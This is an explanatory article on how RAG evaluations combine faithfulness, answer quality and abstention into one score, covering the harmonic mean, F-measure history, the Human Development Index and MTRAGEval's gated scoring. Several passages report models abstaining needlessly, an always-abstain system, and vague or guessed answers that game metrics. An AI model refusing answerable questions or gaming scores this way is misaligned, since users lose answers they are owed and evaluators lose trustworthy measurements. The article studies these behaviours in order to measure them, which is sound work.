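# Harmonic-mean scores that combine faithfulness, answer quality and abstention

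## What is being measured, and how can several measurements become one number?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a document collection, and a language model receives them along with the question it has to answer. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the method: a model cannot answer questions about events later than its training, and even the largest models struggle to memorise facts that rarely appear in the training text.

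An evaluator of a RAG system wants to know whether the passages support the answer (faithfulness), how good the answer is (answer quality), and whether the model declines when the documents do not contain an answer (abstention). Contests and leaderboards also have to rank systems, so their organisers often combine these measurements into one score. Many use the harmonic mean, which is the number of components divided by the sum of their reciprocals. One example is MTRAGEval, a 2026 shared task (a contest in which many teams run their own systems on the same test). *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), one team's report, says that the organisers rank systems that write full answers by the harmonic mean of several metrics of response quality and faithfulness. *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a second team's report, adds that the official evaluation also covers abstention on unanswerable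 questions.

### One question, four responses

Suppose a user asks, "What are two capital cities on the Danube?", and the search system returns two passages. One reads, "The Danube passes through Vienna, the capital of Austria, and then through Bratislava, the capital of Slovakia." The other reads, "The Danube rises in the Black Forest and flows into the Black Sea." Here are four responses a model might give.

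| Response | Claims | Claims the passages support | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two capitals on the Danube are Vienna and Bratislava." | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| "The Danube rises in the Black Forest and flows into the Black Sea." | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| "Budapest and Belgrade are capitals on the Danube." | 2 | 0 | 0.0 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Faithfulness here is the number of claims in the response that the passages support, divided by the total number of claims in the response. Es and colleagues automate the count with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. With one prompt, the judge breaks the response into short statements. With another, it reads the passages and gives a brief explanation and then a yes-or-no verdict for each statement. The Ragas software documentation (*Faithfulness*) gives an example in which the passage gives Einstein's birth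 date as 14 March 1879 and the response is "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879." The passage supports the country but not the date, so the score is 1/2.

That fraction depends on how the judge splits the response into statements. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) splits a response that places Einstein's birth in "Barcelona Spain, 1879" into three statements: one for the city, one for the country and one for the year. Against a passage that supports only the year, the response scores 1/3. If the judge had treated the city and country as one statement, the response would score 1/2.

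The Budapest response is entirely true, but it scores zero because faithfulness measures whether the passages support the answer. Es and colleagues want the passages to justify the answer, and a reader who looked for Budapest in these two would find nothing. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that an answer can also be faithful to an incorrect passage. If a faulty document placed Prague on the Danube, a model that repeated the error would get full marks for faithfulness.

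### Comparing a response with a reference answer

Answer quality covers how correct, complete and relevant an answer is. Evaluators usually judge it against a reference answer that people have prepared. To build *MTRAG*, the benchmark behind MTRAGEval, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) had annotators repair model-written drafts until each was faithful to the passages, appropriate to the question, natural and complete.

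Suppose the reference for the Danube question is "Vienna and Bratislava are capitals on the Danube." The comparison that takes the least computation counts shared words. ROUGE-L, a common metric of this type, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The correct response in the table names the cities last, so the longest sequence it shares with the reference is "capitals on the Danube", four of the reference's eight words. The Budapest response shares six, all but the names of the two cities, so it gets the higher ROUGE-L score. "Paris and Madrid are capitals on the Danube" would score just as high. The example is contrived, and the effect is smaller in longer texts, but the weakness is general. Ispas and colleagues observe that word-overlap metrics cannot capture similarity of meaning.

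Embedding overlap is meant to fix this. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in its context, and words with related meanings tend to get similar lists. BERT-Recall matches each word of the reference with the most similar word in the response and averages the similarities. Katsis and colleagues treat it as an approximation of completeness and note that it tends to favour longer answers. A paraphrase no longer lowers the score much. But Budapest and Vienna may well have similar embeddings, so an answer with the wrong name can still score nearly as high as the right one.

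Another method, used by Ispas and colleagues, splits both the response and the reference into claims and counts the matches. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the response contains. The F1 score also penalises claims that appear only in the response. Suppose the reference names Vienna and Bratislava, and the response names both but adds where the river rises and where it ends. Its recall is 1, but its F1 is 2/(2 + 0.5 × 2), or 0.67, even though all four of its claims are faithful. Whether the extra geography is a fault depends on what the user wanted, but the evaluator's choice of metric determines whether it is penalised.

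An LLM judge can make the whole comparison. Katsis and colleagues give several judge models the response, the reference answer and the passages, ask them to rate the response considering faithfulness, appropriateness and completeness, and keep the median rating. A judge can recognise paraphrases that word counts miss, though it also makes errors. Because this overall rating partly reflects faithfulness, a composite that adds a separate faithfulness score counts some of that property twice. The "answer correctness" metric in Ragas' *Metrics* is also a mixture, combining a factual comparison with the reference and an embedding similarity, with default weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

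Es and colleagues propose a measure of answer relevance for evaluators who have no reference answers. A language model reads the response and writes questions that the response would answer. The score is the average embedding similarity between those questions and the real one. Es and colleagues deliberately leave factual accuracy out of this metric. The Budapest response and the false one about Paris and Madrid would both lead the model to write questions about capitals on the Danube, so both would score well.

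### Declining to answer

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. "I don't know" is a clear abstention, but evaluators differ on how to classify hedged replies that fall between that and a direct answer, such as "I can't be certain, but Vienna may be one of them". The judge prompt in *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, but not direct answers that lack sufficient caveats. Katsis and colleagues count a reply that contains even a partial answer as an answer. The Vienna reply could therefore be an abstention on *AbstentionBench* and an answer on Katsis and colleagues' benchmark.

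Whether abstaining is right depends on the documents. Wen and colleagues describe how dataset builders have made questions unanswerable by pairing them with irrelevant passages, supplying too little context, or removing the paragraphs that held the answer. If the search system's whole collection lacked the passage about Vienna and Bratislava, "I don't know" would become the right response to the Danube question, and the Budapest response would count as an error even though it is true.

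| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | The answer may be good or bad, faithful or not | Needless abstention |
| **Unanswerable question** | An answer without support | Correct abstention |

Researchers have several names for the rates in this table. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a refusal rate on unanswerable questions and a "False-Unknown rate", the share of answerable questions on which the model replies "I don't know". *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) uses answerable accuracy, the share of answerable questions that the model gets right, and unanswerable accuracy, the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains.

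Metrics with similar names can have different denominators. Suppose a test has 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions. A model answers 60 of the answerable ones correctly and 12 wrongly, and declines 8. It declines 12 of the unanswerable ones and answers 8. Its answerable accuracy is 60/80, or 0.75, and its unanswerable accuracy is 12/20, or 0.60. Wen and colleagues also list abstention recall, which might sound like unanswerable accuracy. But its denominator also includes the 12 answerable questions that the model got wrong, on the reasoning that it should have abstained on those too. The model's abstention recall is therefore 12/32, or 0.38.

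### What each component misses

A system can get perfect faithfulness by copying a passage, whatever the question was. The Black Forest response does this. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe a subtler version in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of factuality benchmarks from Google. A user asks for the main reasons why a company's third-quarter revenue fell, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports that sentence, but the sentence gives none of the reasons the user asked for. Because short, vague replies can raise a faithfulness score, Cheng and colleagues have LLM judges check whether each response addresses the request, and they count the ones that fail as inaccurate.

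Measuring answer quality alone has the opposite fault. If only correct answers earn credit, a model never scores worse by guessing than by saying "I don't know", and it scores better whenever the guess is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such evaluations reward unwarranted guessing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations (confident falsehoods) are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a hypothetical always-abstain system, which declines every question, would have an answerable accuracy of zero, even though it would never make a false claim and its unanswerable accuracy would be perfect. Real models show a milder form of this problem. Katsis and colleagues found that two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion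 parameters, did comparatively well on unanswerable questions because they said "I don't know" too often. This lowered their answerability accuracy, the share of all questions on which a model correctly chooses whether to answer or decline. With the correct passages supplied, the two models scored 0.71 and 0.78, against 0.89 for GPT-4o.

One remedy is to report every component. *ragR* (2026), which describes an evaluation package for R, recommends reading the metrics jointly because together they help distinguish search failures from writing failures. Wen and colleagues also advise balancing several measures, since no single metric captures all aspects of performance. Neither recommendation produces a ranking. When one system is more faithful and another writes more complete answers, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each property, and choosing a formula for a composite score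 is one way to do that.

### Four formulas

The formulas combine *n* components x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, each between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The last column gives each formula's result for a system that scores 0.9 on two components and 0.3 on the third.

| Composite | Formula | Result for 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 0.62 |
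| Harmonic mean | n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ) | 0.54 |
| Minimum | the smallest of x₁, …, xₙ | 0.30 |

For the harmonic mean, the reciprocals are 1.11, 1.11 and 3.33, which add up to 5.56, and 3 divided by 5.56 is 0.54. The weak component contributes 3.33 of that total, three times as much as either strong one, which is why the result is so far below the arithmetic mean. The four results always come in this order, from the arithmetic mean down to the minimum. They are equal when all components are equal, so a system with 0.7 on everything gets 0.7 from each formula. If a component is exactly 0, its reciprocal does not exist, and the convention is to set the harmonic mean to 0, the value it approaches as the component shrinks.

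The overall FACTS score is the arithmetic mean of four benchmark results. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of abstention in models that answer questions about images, instead uses the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, 2ab/(a + b), where a and b are the two accuracies. A model with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.60 would score 0.67. The stated aim is to penalise methods that improve one accuracy by ruining the other.

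An evaluator can also combine the verdicts on each response before averaging across responses. In the image-question part of FACTS, Cheng and colleagues accept a response only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of the known ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage check on 67.7% of responses and the contradiction check on 58.8%, but passed both on only 46.9%. The harmonic mean of the two pass rates is 62.9%, calculated here from percentages published to one decimal place. The joint rate can't be calculated from the two pass rates alone, since they are compatible with any joint rate from 26.5% to 58.8%.

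Different scores can rank the same systems or answers differently, and rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's coefficient, when there are no ties, is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both coefficients run from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings, and neither depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

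## Why do evaluators choose the harmonic mean?

Evaluators choose the harmonic mean partly out of habit, since language researchers were averaging scores this way long before RAG existed. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, report that many publications give no reason for using the formula, or say only that it is common in their field. The habit goes back to a 1970s argument about search systems. Whether that argument also applies to faithfulness and answer quality depends on its assumptions.

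### The original argument

For a search system, precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieves. In the *Evaluation* chapter of the textbook *Information Retrieval*, Van Rijsbergen (1979) reviewed earlier ways of combining the two, such as adding them, and found many "rather ad hoc".

Suppose a collection holds 10 relevant documents, and a system returns 5 documents, 4 of them relevant. Precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. Van Rijsbergen's measure, E, is the number of documents that are either relevant or returned but not both (here 6 missed and 1 irrelevant), divided by the combined size of the relevant and returned sets, 10 + 5. E is therefore 7/15, and 1 − E is 8/15 (about 0.53), which is the harmonic mean of 0.8 and 0.4.

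Van Rijsbergen did not think this was enough to justify the formula, so he worked out what user preferences would make it suitable. His argument starts from a user's ranking of all possible pairs of precision and recall. It assumes that the user can compare any two pairs and does so consistently, and that if more recall is an improvement at one level of precision, it is an improvement at every level. Given a few further technical conditions, a theorem from measurement theory guarantees that some function of precision plus some function of recall will reproduce the ranking.

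The theorem leaves the two functions open, so van Rijsbergen added two assumptions about the user. The first is decreasing marginal effectiveness: a user may give up a point of precision for a point of recall, but will not keep making that trade. The second is that the rate at which the user trades one for the other depends on the ratio of precision to recall. The harmonic mean satisfies both assumptions. At precision P and recall R, a small gain in recall offsets a loss of precision (P/R)² times as large. At a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, the user would give up about four points of precision for one of recall. The rate is the same at 0.4 and 0.2 because the ratio is still 2.

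Other formulas satisfy these assumptions. Christen and colleagues note that taking logarithms instead of reciprocals also produces trade-off curves of the required shape. Logarithms lead to the geometric mean, under which the rate is P/R, or two points of precision for one of recall in the example. They conclude that choosing the reciprocal seems arbitrary. Van Rijsbergen acknowledged that the theory does not yield a unique measure. The derivation describes a kind of user the harmonic mean would suit, but includes no data on whether real users are like that.

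The formula spread through contests. In 1992 the fourth Message Understanding Conference, which tested systems that extract structured information from text, adopted 1 − E under the name "F-measure". Christen and colleagues quote a recollection that someone took the name by accident from a different function F in the same book. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn’t measure*, attributes the measure's popularity to that conference and to TREC, a series of search contests.

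### Weights

For users who care more about one component, van Rijsbergen's general formula gives precision a weight α and recall a weight 1 − α. The usual modern form replaces α with β, the number of times recall is more important than precision:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, the score is the ordinary harmonic mean, known as F1. The search system above has an F1 of 0.53, an F2 of 0.44 and an F0.5 of 0.67. The score approaches recall as β grows and precision as β shrinks.

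Because α = 1/(1 + β²), F2 gives precision a weight of 0.2 and recall a weight of 0.8, which is four to one and not two to one. "Twice as important" refers to the point of indifference. Under F2, a point of precision and a point of recall are worth the same when recall is twice precision. (The chapter prints this condition the other way up, as P/R = β, but differentiating its formula gives R/P = β.)

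For n components with weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1, the weighted harmonic mean is

H = 1 / (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + … + wₙ/xₙ)

Van Rijsbergen notes that the argument extends to more than two factors, and to factors other than precision and recall. So in principle it covers a score that combines faithfulness, answer quality and abstention, provided that the people who rely on it have preferences of the required kind.

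### A strong component cannot rescue a weak one

Most evaluators who explain their choice give a simpler reason. Christen and colleagues cite a well-known data-mining textbook from 2000, in which Han and Kamber argue that the harmonic mean discourages systems from sacrificing one measure too drastically for another. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) make a similar case for using it on language-model leaderboards, most of which used the arithmetic mean.

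The harmonic mean is appealing because it gives a low score to a system that does badly on either answerable or unanswerable questions. A system that always abstains has an accuracy of 0 on answerable questions and 1 on unanswerable ones, so its arithmetic mean is 0.50. That ranks it above a real system with accuracies of 0.55 and 0.40, whose arithmetic mean is 0.475. The harmonic mean reverses the ranking, giving the always-abstain system 0 and the real system 0.46. A system that always answers also gets 0, since it is wrong on every unanswerable question.

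Low scores above zero also limit the result. If one of n components is x and all the others are perfect, the harmonic mean is nx/(1 + (n − 1)x). With three components and x = 0.1, that is 0.25, while the arithmetic mean is 0.70. The limit weakens as the evaluator adds components. A system with one score of 0.3 and perfect scores elsewhere gets 0.46 with two components, 0.56 with three and 0.68 with five. Adding easy components therefore reduces the penalty for a single low score, which was the reason for choosing the harmonic mean.

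### Equal weights are rarely equal

The same property has a less obvious consequence. Write S for the sum of the reciprocals, so that H = n/S. If component xᵢ rises by a small amount d, its reciprocal falls by about d/xᵢ², and so does S. H then rises by about nd/(S²xᵢ²). Substituting S = n/H gives a rise of d × H²/(nxᵢ²), so the effective weight of component i is

H² / (n xᵢ²)

The earlier system, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, has a harmonic mean of 0.54. The table gives the effective weights of these scores under each formula, where G stands for the geometric mean.

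| Composite | Effective weight | Each 0.9 | The 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1/n | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Geometric mean | G/(n xᵢ) | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Harmonic mean | H²/(n xᵢ²) | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| Minimum | 1 for the weakest, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1 |

All three components have the same nominal weight, but under the harmonic mean the weakest, at 0.30, has nine times the effective weight of either of the others, at 0.90. Raising the weak score to 0.31 would improve the combined score slightly more than raising a strong one to 0.99. With nominal weights wᵢ, a component's effective weight is wᵢH²/xᵢ², where H is the harmonic mean and xᵢ is the component's score. An evaluator could cancel the imbalance by giving each strong component nine times the nominal weight of the weak one, but this would work only for systems with these scores.

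Giving the lowest component the most weight may be what the evaluator wants if that component is low because the systems are bad at something important. But a component can also be low because its metric is harsh. In the Danube example, a correct answer contained only half of the reference's words in the right order. If a harmonic mean combines a word-overlap score of around 0.4 with an LLM judge's rating of around 0.8, one point of word overlap affects the composite about as much as four points of the rating for nearly every system in the contest. The organisers may not have meant word overlap to matter that much.

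### Precision and recall share a numerator

Another common defence, which Shavrina and Malykh rely on, is that the harmonic mean is the right average for rates. The standard illustration is a car that drives 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h. It covers 120 km in three hours, so its average speed is 40 km/h, the harmonic mean of 30 and 60. The harmonic mean gives the correct average here because both speeds have the same numerator, 60 km.

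Precision and recall are alike in this respect. Let TP be the number of relevant documents retrieved, FP the number of irrelevant ones retrieved and FN the number of relevant ones missed. Precision is TP/(TP + FP) and recall is TP/(TP + FN). Adding the numerators and adding the denominators gives

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the search system above, that is 8/(8 + 1 + 6), or 8/15 again. The F1 score for matching an answer's claims with a reference's claims has the same form. So does the F-score of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Both components of that score have the number of correct answers as their numerator.

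Faithfulness and answer quality have no such common count. If a passage supports the claim that the Danube rises in the Black Forest, the claim adds to the numerator of faithfulness, but it adds nothing to recall against a reference that names Vienna and Bratislava. If the quality score is a judge's rating, it may not be a count. The harmonic mean of faithfulness and quality is still between 0 and 1, but it is not a proportion of anything. Even for precision and recall, Christen and colleagues consider the argument from rates misleading, because precision is a proportion of the retrieved items and recall is a proportion of the relevant ones.

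So using the harmonic mean for RAG has to be justified by a judgement about which trade-offs are acceptable. Suppose one system scores 0.95 on faithfulness and 0.50 on answer quality, and another scores 0.70 and 0.65. The second has the higher harmonic mean, 0.67 to 0.66, but the first has the higher arithmetic and geometric means. The second system writes better answers, but 30% of its claims lack support, compared with 5% for the first. A hospital would probably want the first, while people looking for holiday ideas might prefer the second. The weights are also a judgement, because the mathematics doesn't determine them. If the hospital kept the harmonic mean but gave faithfulness two thirds of the weight instead of half, the first system would lead by 0.73 to 0.68.

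### Objections to the F-score

Powers lists seven flaws in the F-score and considers bias arguably the most serious. The word "water" is a noun roughly 90% of the time and a verb the rest. A program that always labels it a noun has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.9 on nouns, so its F1 is 0.95, though it never recognises a verb. Powers reports that developers commonly raised their F-scores by guessing like this instead of using principled statistical methods. A different average would not have prevented this, because any mean of 0.9 and 1.0, weighted or not, lies between them.

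The example also applies to abstention. If 90% of a test's questions are answerable and a system answers everything, its F1 for picking out the answerable questions is 0.95, because F1 doesn't count correct abstentions, which are the true negatives here. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies, as in *Dr. No*, would be 0. Both scores are harmonic means, but only the second has a component for unanswerable questions, so the choice of components can matter more than the choice of average.

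Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, object to the formula itself. They study programs that decide whether two database records refer to the same person or thing, and they show that F1 is also a weighted arithmetic mean:

F1 = pR + (1 − p)P, where p = P/(P + R)

The weight on recall, p, depends on the program under test. Christen and colleagues give two classifiers with the same F1 of 0.769. One has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, so its weight on recall is 0.592. The other has a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933, so its weight on recall is 0.412. They liken this to measuring with an elastic ruler, and argue that the importance of recall should come from the problem at hand. Small changes have a more lopsided effect than these weights suggest. Christen and colleagues treat one point of recall as worth p/(1 − p) points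 of precision, but the true figure is the square of that ratio, because p itself changes with recall. Hand and Christen accept F1 as a fair comparison only between programs that declare the same number of matches, because p is then the same for all of them.

Christen and colleagues consider F1 suitable when correct decisions about one class don't matter, such as the irrelevant pages that a document search correctly leaves out. They recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside it. For researchers who want a number with a direct meaning, they recommend F* ("F-star"), which is TP/(TP + FP + FN), the share of correct decisions among all items that are relevant or were labelled relevant. F* ranks systems in the same order as F1. Alternatively, they suggest an arithmetic mean with explicitly stated weights, by default a half each.

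Van Rijsbergen's own assumptions support a reply to the elastic ruler objection. If a user cares more about recall when recall is low, the weights ought to change with the scores. The weights depend only on the scores, so two systems with the same precision and recall always get the same weights, whatever technology they use. The disagreement is about whether a property's importance should stay constant as a system gets better or worse at it. Someone who thinks it should stay constant should use the arithmetic mean. But constant weights are hard to defend too, since Hand and Christen themselves say that researchers typically struggle to put a number on the relative value of precision and recall.

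### The Human Development Index

Development economists have had much the same argument. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines countries' scores for life expectancy, education and income per person, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2010 the programme switched from the arithmetic mean of the three scores to the geometric mean, which lets a high score make up for a low one less than the arithmetic mean does, but more than the harmonic mean does.

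Rodríguez (2010), who was head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. Under the new formula, a country gains most from improving the dimension in which it has least, whereas the old formula gave an improvement in health the same value however healthy the country already was.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated the price that the new formula put on a year of life expectancy. The index had always implied such a price, which is the rise in income per person that would keep a country's score the same if life expectancy fell by a year. Under the new formula, the price in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, was $0.51 a year, less than 0.3% of mean income. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents a person and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised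 its score. In the richest countries, the price was about $9,000. The highest price was over 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's.

The price of longevity was low because Zimbabwe's income was very close to the lower bound of the income scale, which raised the effective weight on income and lowered the weight on longevity, as a post on the World Bank's blog explains. A harmonic mean would have made the price even lower, because it squares the relative weight that longevity has under the geometric mean, which is the income score divided by the longevity score.

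Rodríguez rejected such readings, arguing that the index measures people's capabilities and does not put a value on life. He also calculated that the practical effect was small, since sub-Saharan Africa's score was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old. NYU DRI's reply, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), held the data constant and found that the switch considerably lowered the scores of low-scoring countries, which are disproportionately in that region.

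Ravallion proposed a different index with less extreme trade-offs. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later article in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, finds that Ravallion's index has more sensible trade-offs but that the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. An evaluator of RAG systems could face the same problem, since a formula can rank familiar systems plausibly and still imply trade-offs that nobody would accept if they were stated explicitly.

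UNDP has kept the geometric mean, but its education score is an arithmetic mean of two measures, the schooling that adults have had and the schooling that children can expect (*Human Development Report 2025 technical notes*, 2025). Many developing countries have low attainment among adults but are eager to get every child into school, and UNDP lets children's expected schooling make up for adults' low attainment. An evaluator could likewise take the arithmetic mean of two answer-quality metrics and keep the harmonic mean for combining quality with faithfulness.

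The choice of mean often changes a score only a little. Benin's three scores are 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, and its published index is 0.515. Using those scores, which UNDP rounds to three decimals, the arithmetic mean would be 0.525 and the harmonic mean 0.505, while the minimum, 0.396, is much lower.

The minimum rules out compensation altogether, but it ignores every score except the lowest. Two systems with a faithfulness of 0.3 would tie even if one had an answer quality of 0.5 and the other 0.8. This breaks van Rijsbergen's condition that if a change in one component improves the overall score at one level of the other component, it should do so at every level. The harmonic and geometric means also break this condition, but only when a component is exactly zero.

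### What the components must be like

A harmonic mean needs positive scores. Shavrina and Malykh warn that some metrics in language benchmarks, such as correlation coefficients, can be negative. The harmonic mean of 0.5 and −0.25 is −1, which is below both scores, and the formula divides by zero for 0.5 and −0.5. Missing scores also need care. In one of their leaderboards, the human entry has 0.00001 in place of a score for sentence retrieval. The harmonic mean they print for humans, 93.13, matches the value recomputed from the other three scores alone, which are given to one decimal place. With the placeholder included, it would have been about 0.00004.

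The harmonic mean also needs each scale to have a meaningful zero. UNDP sets the bottom of its life-expectancy scale at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century fell below that, and it calls such points "natural zeros". Judges' ratings seldom have one. Suppose an LLM judge rates answers from 1 to 5, and a system with a faithfulness of 0.9 gets an average rating of 2. Dividing the rating by 5 gives a quality score of 0.40 and a harmonic mean of 0.55. Rescaling the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1 gives a quality score of 0.25 and a harmonic mean of 0.39. With the first conversion, a system with the same faithfulness that gets the worst rating on every answer still has a composite of 0.33, so total failure on quality never brings the composite to zero.

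Finally, the harmonic mean requires component scores on comparable scales. Suppose system A scores 0.9 on faithfulness and 0.4 on answer quality, and system B scores 0.5 and 0.6. A's harmonic mean is slightly higher, at 0.554 to 0.545. If a stricter rubric halves every quality score, B leads by 0.375 to 0.327, even though the answers are the same. The geometric mean would rank A first under both rubrics, because halving one component for every system multiplies all the geometric means by the same factor. This is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean when combining metrics with unrelated scales.

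## How does the MTRAGEval score work, step by step?

MTRAGEval gives each response three scores, one of which is itself a harmonic mean. It replaces these scores with 0 or 1 when the system should have declined to answer or did decline. It then averages each score over the whole test and takes the harmonic mean of the three averages.

### The benchmark and the contest

IBM researchers built MTRAG to test RAG in conversations, where a question may depend on what came before it. For example, a user might ask who runs Apple and then ask "its address?", and the system has to work out whose address the user wants. Katsis and colleagues collected 110 conversations with an average of 7.7 questions each. Each question, together with the conversation before it, is a separate test item, for a total of 842. The documents come from Wikipedia, a personal finance forum, government websites and a cloud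 provider's technical documentation.

Annotators wrote the conversations by chatting with a working RAG system. After each question, they corrected the set of passages the system had found, then repaired its draft answer on 92% of the turns. They also labelled each question as answerable, partially answerable or unanswerable from the documents, except for a few remarks such as "Thank you", which the evaluation leaves out.

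MTRAGEval is part of SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks in language processing, and has three subtasks. Task A tests only search. In Task B, each system receives passages chosen by the annotators, so the task measures only how well it writes from them. In Task C, each system must find its own passages before answering. In their task proposal, *MTRAGEval*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues planned to take only one question from each new conversation, because a full conversation would give away the answers to its earlier questions. According to IBM's *MTRAGEval* page, entrants would not be told which questions were answerable, and each team could submit one run per subtask.

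*Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* cites a follow-up benchmark, MTRAG-UN, as the source of the official test set. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) describes 666 items from six document collections, the original four plus two new ones on banking and telecoms. The Task B test had 507 items, all from the original four collections, so it was probably MTRAG-UN without the banking and telecoms items.

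MTRAG-UN also adds underspecified questions. For example, a user asks when "the season" of *Grey's Anatomy* began, but the passages cover several seasons, so the system should ask which one. The three MTRAG scores don't suit such questions, so Rosenthal and colleagues use a separate LLM judge to check whether the response asks for clarification. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026), the report of the team that won Task B, states that the contest leaderboard left these questions out. A system that never asked for clarification therefore lost nothing in the ranking. Without the 78 underspecified questions, 429 items counted: 285 answerable, 47 partially answerable and 97 unanswerable.

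### Three scores for each response

In the names of the scores, RB stands for "reference-based" and RL for "reference-less", depending on whether the score uses the reference answer.

| Score | What the evaluator compares the response with | Method |
|---|---|---|
| RB_alg | Reference answer and passages | Harmonic mean of BERT-Recall, BERT-K-Precision and ROUGE-L |
| RB_llm | Reference answer and passages | Median rating from several LLM judges |
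| RL_F | Passages | Ragas faithfulness: share of claims that the passages support |

BERT-Recall compares the response with the reference answer using embeddings, and ROUGE-L compares them by shared word sequences. BERT-K-Precision also uses embeddings, but it matches each word of the response with the most similar word in the passages, so a response that stays close to the passages' wording scores well.

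The correct answer to the Danube question, "Two capitals on the Danube are Vienna and Bratislava", shares a sequence of four words with the eight-word reference. The response has nine words, so its ROUGE-L precision is 4/9, its recall is 4/8 and its F1 is 0.47. Suppose BERT-Recall is 0.85 and BERT-K-Precision is 0.80. RB_alg is then 3/(1/0.47 + 1/0.85 + 1/0.80), or 0.66. This is about a third below the maximum, mostly because the response puts the cities at the end of the sentence. At these values, a small change in ROUGE-L changes RB_alg about three times as much as an equal change in either of the other two scores.

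Even the human-repaired reference answers averaged only 0.88 for RB_alg on MTRAG when graded with the annotators' passages. A reference answer matches itself perfectly on BERT-Recall and ROUGE-L, so nearly all of the loss must come from BERT-K-Precision. An RB_alg of 0.88 implies a BERT-K-Precision of roughly 0.7. The reference answers' final composite on MTRAG was 0.89, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1.

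All three scores measure faithfulness to some degree. RL_F measures only faithfulness, the RB_llm rating partly reflects it, and BERT-K-Precision approximates it inside RB_alg. None measures only whether the response addresses the question. Katsis and colleagues tried the Ragas answer-relevance metric, which guesses a question from the response and compares it with the real one. They found it unsuitable for conversations, where the guessed question, such as "What is Apple's address?", can look quite different from the real one, "its address?".

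Katsis and colleagues chose these three scores after comparing several candidates with human judgements. They said they used them to show trends among models "rather than declare winners". The contest later used the same scores to pick winners, though IBM's page warns entrants that systems with close scores may rank far apart.

### The gate

These scores make little sense for "I don't know", which has no claims to check and may share no words with the passages. Before applying the scores, the evaluator therefore runs another LLM judge, which decides whether the response contains an answer. Katsis and colleagues measured this judge's accuracy at over 97%. Its verdict and the annotators' label for the question together determine what happens to each of the three scores:

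| | The response answers, fully or partly | The response declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable or partially answerable question** | Keep the score | 0 |
| **Unanswerable question** | 0 | 1 |

Gating means replacing all three of an item's scores by 0 or 1 in this way. If a system declines the Danube question when the passages name Vienna and Bratislava, it gets 0 for RB_alg, RB_llm and RL_F, although it has made no unfaithful claim. If the passages don't contain the answer and the system replies with the accurate but useless sentence about the Black Forest, it also gets 0 for all three, including faithfulness, as long as the judge counts the sentence as an answer. After gating, RL_F therefore depends on both faithfulness and how often the system chose correctly between answering and declining.

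### From single responses to a ranking

Here is an invented test with four questions, two of them unanswerable. The scores are those after gating.

| Question | Response | RB_alg | RB_llm | RL_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Answers | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Answerable | Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | Declines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanswerable | Answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

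The composite is the harmonic mean of the bottom row, 3/(1/0.375 + 1/0.45 + 1/0.50), or 0.44. An evaluator could also take the harmonic mean of each row and then average the four results, which would give 0.43.

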